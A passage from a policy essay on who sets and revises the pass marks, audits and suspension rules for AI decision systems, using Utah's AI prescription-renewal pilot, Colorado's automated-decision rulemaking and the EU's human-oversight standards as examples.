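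Random samples usually miss rare disasters, so some single events should also trigger a response. If the miner's renewal puts him in hospital, the state could suspend metformin renewals that day and let the system keep renewing asthma inhalers while someone investigates. A partial suspension is less disruptive than a complete one, so officials are more likely to order it. Whoever orders it should not work for the company or depend on the savings from automation. Outside auditors could supply the evidence. Reason reported in June that Utah was exploring the use of such auditors, and according to Stevens, the August AI pilot includes third-party evaluation.

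An update to the model can make earlier audit results irrelevant. The Doctronic agreement requires the AI office to approve changes to the company's proposal in writing, but it doesn't require the state to approve a new version of the model. To re-approve a model without repeating the whole trial, the institution can run the old and new versions on the same past cases, say 10,000, and have people examine only those where the results differ. If 150 differ, and the new version is right in 90 of them and the old one in 60, the new version makes 30 fewer errors. The examiners should still check whether the 60 new errors fall mostly on one group, such as self-employed people.

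An institution that rents a model from a developer also has to make sure the developer cannot change it without notice. The contract should fix the model's version, require several months' warning before the developer retires that version, and let the institution return to the old version if the new one fails.

Finally, the institution needs enough staff to take over the system's cases. Deciding 8,300 cases a month at six minutes each takes about 830 hours, or seven officers who each spend 120 hours a month on cases. If the institution has kept only two officers, they can decide 2,400 cases a month, and the queue grows by about 5,900 a month. Knowing this, a manager will be very reluctant to suspend the system, whatever the audit finds. The same problem arises if the company withdraws. Doctronic may also end its agreement with Utah at any time and for any reason, which would leave its patients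 to find a doctor.

The institution can prepare for a suspension without keeping all seven officers idle. It could continue paying existing claimants, extend expiring prescriptions for 30 days where that is safe, and contract with another agency for temporary staff. The officers who audit 400 cases a month will still know how to decide them. Before the examiner grants permission, the institution should switch the system off for a week and measure how long the queue gets.

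## Who sets the criteria and by what procedure

Someone has to decide that a prescription system needs 98 percent agreement, or that 16 errors in a sample of 400 are enough to suspend it. An institution that sets these thresholds itself may choose ones it can easily meet. Often a legislature, regulator or court has already set some of the criteria, and an examiner must know how that body chose them to judge how good they are.

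### Seven kinds of body

| Body | Authority | Evidence | Whom it hears | Speed | How it revises a criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | The constitution | Testimony, and whatever members look for | Voters, lobbyists, officials | Months to years | Amends the law |
| Regulator making rules | A statute | Written comments and a hearing | Anyone who comments | About six months in Colorado | Repeats the procedure |
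| Central government office | The government's control of its own departments | The departments' experience | Mostly departments and experts | Potentially quick, as it needs no vote | Reissues its directive |
| Technical standards body | A government request, and a law that gives standards legal effect | Experts' knowledge of current practice | Whoever can send experts | Years | Publishes a new edition |
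| Court | Its jurisdiction over a dispute | What the parties present | The parties, sometimes governments | About two years from referral to ruling in the SCHUFA case | Decides a later case |
| Professional board | A licensing statute | Its members' own practice | The profession, and the public at open meetings | Weeks, if it only gives advice | Changes its rules or advice |
| Agency negotiating a permit | A statute that lets it waive rules | The applicant's data and reviewers' opinions | The applicant and the reviewers | Months | Amends one agreement |

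A legislature has the best claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, but it rarely knows enough to set a pass mark for AI decisions about blood thinners. An agency negotiating a permit knows the product in detail but has no electoral mandate to decide how many injuries are tolerable. Courts rule only on the questions brought to them, which is partly why the SCHUFA judgment left open how closely a bank must follow a score before the score counts as the decision. Canada's Treasury Board can use its Directive on Automated Decision-Making to bind federal departments, but not banks.

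Most criteria are set at several levels. A legislature requires "meaningful" review, a regulator defines the word, and an agency or company turns the definition into a number. The agency or company can easily end up deciding how much harm to accept, and few people see that decision.

### A negotiated permit: Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can grant a permit only if the head of the agency that regulates the industry also signs, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For prescriptions, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. Together, the office and the agency can relax a rule for one company for a limited time. Only the legislature, or the agency through its own rulemaking, can change the rule for everyone.

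Doctronic's agreement was signed in October 2025. The Utah Department of Commerce later told the state's medical licensing board that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the state had adopted many of the changes they suggested. The board had no part in this. Its chair, Alan Smith, learned of the launch from the news, according to The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, a Russian summary of an Associated Press report. A council of five AI specialists, none of them a physician, has overseen the system since January, according to the same summary.

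On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state in a letter to suspend the pilot. The department refused the next day, reminding the members that the board is only advisory. It added in a footnote that such letters may come only out of public meetings. The department may well be right about the law, but it had signed the agreement without giving the board anything to discuss at a meeting.

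The state can fairly reply that it did consult doctors, but doctors selected by an agency mostly answer the questions it asks. A standing board can also raise problems publicly without being asked. The board is not neutral either, because its members belong to a profession that charges for the visits Doctronic would replace. These are reasons to hear the board early but not give it a veto.

The procedure has since changed. The AI office now describes four steps for a clinical proposal:

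1. The office works out what the system would do, which rules stand in its way and how risky it is.
2. Independent clinicians and a network of clinical leaders assess the evidence and the safeguards.
3. The proposal goes to an AI working group that the medical board set up in 2026, and to other relevant boards.
4. The applicant revises the proposal, usually several times.

On 5 October, Stevens reported three new pilots and said that outside evaluators will also run clinical and technical checks on new proposals. The office says it follows the four steps before approving any clinical pilot, but it cannot have done so for Doctronic's, because the working group did not exist when the company signed.

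Doctronic's agreement has improved in other ways. The office now counts 250 prescriptions separately for each group of drugs, which settles whether the count covers all drugs together. Each group also needs the office's approval before it advances, and two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, are no longer on the list. But the office's description of the conditions for advancing still doesn't include an agreement rate.

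The office also says that participants must carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves, and may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Doctronic's original agreement contained neither term, and neither is among the changes the office lists. This is a weakness of setting criteria permit by permit, because what the office learns from the first agreement may protect only the patients of later companies.

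A federal regulator could set stricter criteria for all of them, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. For now, the negotiated terms are the main criteria Doctronic's system has to meet.

### Rulemaking: Colorado

In May 2024, Colorado passed a law requiring companies to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as loans and hiring. Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have to enforce it, complained that the bill had moved so quickly at the end of the session that nobody had consulted him, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State AG Warns Colorado AI Bill Could Drive Innovation Out of State* (2025). Utah's medical board made a similar complaint. KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) recounts that Weiser and other leading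 Democrats pressed the legislature to delay the law. The legislature moved the start to June 2026.

The law never took effect in that form. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), it omits the duty of reasonable care and the mandatory impact assessments and risk-management programmes. The remaining duties are mostly to tell people about automated decisions and to let them correct their data or ask for human review.

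The Act applies only if a system "materially influences" a decision, and it lets the Attorney General clarify what that means. In August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked the public to choose between a broad interpretation and a narrow one. Under the broad interpretation, a score materially influences a decision unless its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", even if other factors mattered more. Under the narrow one, it might not if other information played a significantly larger role.

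Suppose a loan officer reads an applicant's file for six minutes, sees a score of 540, and refuses the loan mainly because the applicant's income is too low. Under both versions, the presumption would be that the score influenced her, because she saw it and her decision matched it. Under the narrow version, the bank could rebut this fairly easily by showing that she understood the file, studied it independently and had authority to decide. Under the broad version, its best evidence would be a record of her own judgment made before she saw the score. That would encourage banks to have officers record their judgments first, which improved results in some of the experiments Green mentions, so the choice of coverage could also affect how well people review.

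According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office took informal comments until 13 July, published draft rules on 11 August, and promised to consider comments sent by 4 September when it revised the draft. More than sixty arrived in time, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). The office had promised the revision by 23 September but issued it on 6 October, twenty days before the hearing.

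Anyone could speak at Colorado's rulemaking hearing on 26 October, in person or online. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports testimony from industry groups, consumer advocates and individual consumers. One dispute was whether a human review should be judged meaningful by its quality and independence or by whether it changes the outcome. Quality is surely the better test, since a careful reviewer of an accurate system will change few outcomes.

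Industry mostly wanted more time. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for twelve months after publication of the final rules. He also objected that the department had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs and would not be bound by its promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations." EPIC, a privacy group, objected that many of the draft rules would let companies avoid responsibility for harm.

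The department adopted final rules around 20 November, less than four weeks after comments closed. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg says in *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) that a system may materially influence a decision if the decision-maker reviews its output, or if the output filters what the decision-maker sees. That is closer to the broad version. The rules also specify when a company may decline a request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*.

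The department takes the view that the Act does not apply to state and local governments, though it encourages them to comply voluntarily. On that reading, a bank in Denver must explain a refusal, but a public benefits agency there need not unless another law requires it.

### The lawsuit that limits enforcement

The public procedure did not settle when anyone could enforce the rules. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the original law in April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case. *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (Cahill, 2026) summarises four constitutional claims. The one most relevant to setting criteria is that the law was too vague because it left the Attorney General to define key terms later. If courts accepted that argument broadly, legislatures would have to write much more of the detail themselves, which they are badly placed to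 do. Several of xAI's other arguments concern duties that the replacement law seems to have dropped.

Both sides agreed to an order, which a magistrate judge issued on 27 April. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the Act, so its deadline is about 18 December. The Attorney General cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

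*Automated Decisions: State Requirements And Federal Challenges* (2026), another legal commentary, describes the order as covering all violations up to that date. On this reading, if a bank violates the Act in February 2027 and the court rules in June, the Attorney General can never pursue the February violation under the Act. The Act would still bind the bank in February, but nobody could penalise it, since the Act gives individuals no right to sue.

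At the start of December 2026, the rules still needed the Attorney General's formal opinion, filing and publication, and would become final 20 days after publication. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Through 2030, the Attorney General must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before seeking penalties. Colorado produced detailed criteria in about six months, with far more public argument than Utah had, but people may wait much longer before those criteria protect them.

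### Technical standards: the European Union

Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective human oversight without defining how effective it must be. The EU leaves such details to *harmonised standards*, technical documents that a company may follow to show that it complies. Once the European Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show that its product meets those requirements.

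In May 2023 the Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the Act, including one on human oversight, by the end of April 2025. Their members are the national standards bodies of European countries. A joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. The national bodies nominate its experts, whose employers usually pay for their time. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, identified 143 members of the committee in January 2025 and found that more than half worked for companies or consultancies. Trade unions and consumer organisations can take part through European associations, but the national bodies cast the votes.

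This makes sense for questions such as how to log a system's actions, because engineers know what works. Human oversight is harder to treat as an engineering question. A standard might require the manufacturer of a credit system to provide a stop button and a manual, or it might require evidence that trained loan officers catch at least 80 percent of planted errors. The 80 percent threshold would determine how many people lose loans through unnoticed errors, and experts from software companies have no special standing to choose it.

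A draft normally goes to a public enquiry, in which national bodies collect comments, and then to a formal vote. The first planned standard to reach public enquiry, on quality management, got there in October 2025, six months after the whole set was due. That month CEN and CENELEC agreed to let a small group of experts finish the most delayed drafts, and to allow publication after a successful enquiry without the formal vote. These changes save months, but skipping the vote gives critics one fewer opportunity to stop a bad draft.

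The missing standards were one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to postpone the high-risk rules. A committee that voters cannot remove therefore helped delay a law passed by an elected parliament. The EU does not depend entirely on the committee, because the Commission can write "common specifications" itself if suitable standards do not arrive. Until standards or specifications exist, an examiner has only the general wording of Article 14 and should set a measurable requirement for oversight locally.

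### Where 98 percent comes from

Utah's AI office says that an applicant may propose benchmarks, which the office and the licensing agency must approve after hearing from clinical reviewers. It does not explain why Legion's system needs more than 98 percent agreement and Nolla's 95. Even a precise pass mark may be a guess, so an examiner can ask how it was set.

Sometimes an agency copies a number from an earlier agreement. Doctronic's and Legion's agreements both begin with 250 cases, and the later one may have followed the earlier. A copied number makes two companies easy to compare, but it is only as well justified as the original, and less so if the new system can do more harm.

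An applicant's proposed criteria deserve more suspicion because the applicant knows its own results. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that Doctronic told regulators its system had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent care cases, which the company had reviewed itself. A company that believed this figure could propose a 98 percent pass mark for 250 cases, which would sound demanding, and expect to pass about 95 percent of the time.

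The 99.2 percent figure was also a poor guide to the real task, because physicians in the pilot at first agreed with only 91 percent of the recommended renewals. The earlier figure came from urgent care plans, which differ from renewals, and different people did the reviewing. A regulator should therefore ask for the applicant's results on the actual task, judged by independent reviewers, before discussing a pass mark.

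Deriving the number from tolerable harm takes more work. Let *A* be the required agreement rate, *s* the share of disagreements in which the AI's renewal was truly unsafe, and *i* the share of unsafe renewals that cause a serious injury. If the physician catches every unsafe renewal while she reviews, the expected rate of serious injuries once she stops is

(1 − *A*) × *s* × *i*

Suppose the state will tolerate one serious injury in 10,000 renewals, a tenth of disagreements involve an unsafe renewal, and one unsafe renewal in 20 causes a serious injury. (These figures are invented.) Then

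(1 − *A*) × 0.1 × 0.05 ≤ 0.0001

so 1 − *A* can be at most 0.02, and the pass mark is 98 percent. If physicians catch only half of the unsafe renewals, the real danger is twice as large and the mark rises to 99 percent. For a blood thinner, where perhaps half of unsafe renewals would cause a serious injury, it rises to 99.8 percent. Even a perfect run would need about 1,500 cases to support that figure. For an acne cream, with one serious injury per 2,000 disagreements, 80 percent would do.

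The calculation shows that one mark cannot suit a list of 190 drugs. It also gives critics specific figures to dispute. If a pharmacist has data showing that unsafe renewals of one drug cause injuries more often than one time in 20, the mark should change. But nobody can derive the tolerable rate of one in 10,000 from data, so a body with a mandate to make that choice should set it openly. Green's proposal that the public or an elected body approve an agency's justification would fit here, because voters can understand an injury rate much more easily than an agreement rate.

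Most pass marks are probably negotiated. For example, the company wants 95, a clinician wants 99, and they settle on 97 or 98. A negotiated number can still be sound if the parties had good evidence and at least one of them was in a position to refuse. An agency can let readers check this by publishing the company's first proposal, the reviewers' recommendation and the reasons for the final figure. A final figure that matches the company's first proposal suggests that little negotiation took place.

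### When the procedure favours the applicant

Utah's office denies that companies set their own benchmarks, because the state must approve them. But whoever writes the first draft also chooses what to measure. Doctronic proposed measuring agreement with its physicians, and the state then debated and monitored agreement, although hospital admissions would be a better measure of safety. Reviewers can reduce this influence by writing down the outcomes they care about before they read the company's proposal. The new outside evaluators should also help, if the companies they assess cannot choose or dismiss them. The office must approve the evaluators, but it has not said in its published answers who pays them.

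A regulator may also want the industry to succeed. The AI office's official objectives are to observe and learn, to protect the public and to foster innovation. Margaret Busse, who heads the Department of Commerce, said the state's approach gives companies such as Doctronic "the certainty necessary for them to develop impactful solutions", according to ConsumerAffairs' *Utah makes history*. The department told the medical board that it promotes no private company and has no interest in any company's finances.

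That may be true, but it doesn't remove the conflict. An office that exists to run pilots has little to report to the legislature if it rejects every applicant. The required second signature helps less than it seems to, because it comes from the Division of Professional Licensing, which is in the same department as the AI office. A signature from an official outside the department would be a stronger check.

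The people harmed by an AI system's errors often have no part in setting the criteria. Utah's four steps involve clinicians and licensing boards, but patients can only email the office with their concerns. Colorado let anyone testify, but a Monday morning hearing on the meaning of "de minimis" will mostly attract people who are paid to attend. A loan applicant with a short credit history is unlikely to know that the hearing concerns her. An agency can reach such people more directly, for instance by paying twenty patients or refused applicants to spend a day reviewing the proposal and asking them which errors would hurt them most.

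A temporary permit can also outlast its purpose. A Utah pilot may run for 12 months, and the office may extend it up to twice, by 12 months each time. Doctronic's term was due to end in October 2026, and the office said that any continuation would need a separate decision. By the time it makes that decision, patients may rely on the service and the company may have hired staff for it, which would make refusing harder than at the start. The health policy scholar Michelle Mello also warns of "scope creep." According to TechTarget, she argues that a vendor may be able to change an accepted system significantly without facing the scrutiny it faced at first.

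Other states may not wait for Utah's results. Texas and Wyoming have introduced similar relief for AI companies, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho, among others, are preparing bills to license medical AI services, according to The Insider. Many of these bills draw on a template from the Cicero Institute, founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. A state could make the idea permanent law while a physician is still checking every renewal in Utah's pilot.

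Utah created its programme to find out which rules to change, so a pilot that leads to a permanent rule may have worked as intended. The legislature should make that change on new evidence, and the permit should lapse if nobody produces any. It would help if the agreement stated at the outset which results would justify a new law and which would end the pilot.

### What waiting costs

Defenders of quick permits reply that delay also harms people. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) reports supporters' argument that automated refills will improve access, cut costs and free doctors for more important work. A patient who waits six weeks for an appointment may run out of metformin, and no regulator will record the missed doses as a result of caution.

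Suppose 10,000 people need prescription renewals. Without an AI service that decides renewals on its own, 500 of them would run out of their drugs, and five of those would end up in hospital. The service would prevent these five admissions but cause one serious injury. A regulator who banned it to avoid that injury would do more harm than good.

This is a strong reply to the medical board's request for a suspension but a much weaker reason to remove the physician. In Phase One the miner also gets his tablets, perhaps a day later, and a physician has a chance to catch the dangerous renewal. The proper comparison is therefore between the service with review and the service without it, and removing review mainly saves the physician's time. At three minutes each, 10,000 reviews take 500 hours. If she spent those hours seeing patients who now have no doctor, she might well prevent more than one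 injury. If the company instead employed fewer physicians, patients would gain at most a lower fee.

Delay harms people in Colorado too, because it postpones protections. In April the state agreed not to enforce its original law for the time being. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington advocacy group, called it unfortunate that officials had again put off protecting people from documented harms, as Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) reports. Companies could keep making automated decisions while they waited for the rules. Anyone who argues from the harm done by delay should count the people whom unregulated systems are already refusing as well as the patients who cannot yet use a new system.

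An agency can reduce both drawbacks by starting a staged release before it has settled the criteria for removing human review. The reviewed cases then provide the evidence needed to set the pass mark. Because this arrangement is expensive for the company, the company has a reason to help finish the criteria, but also to press for easy ones.
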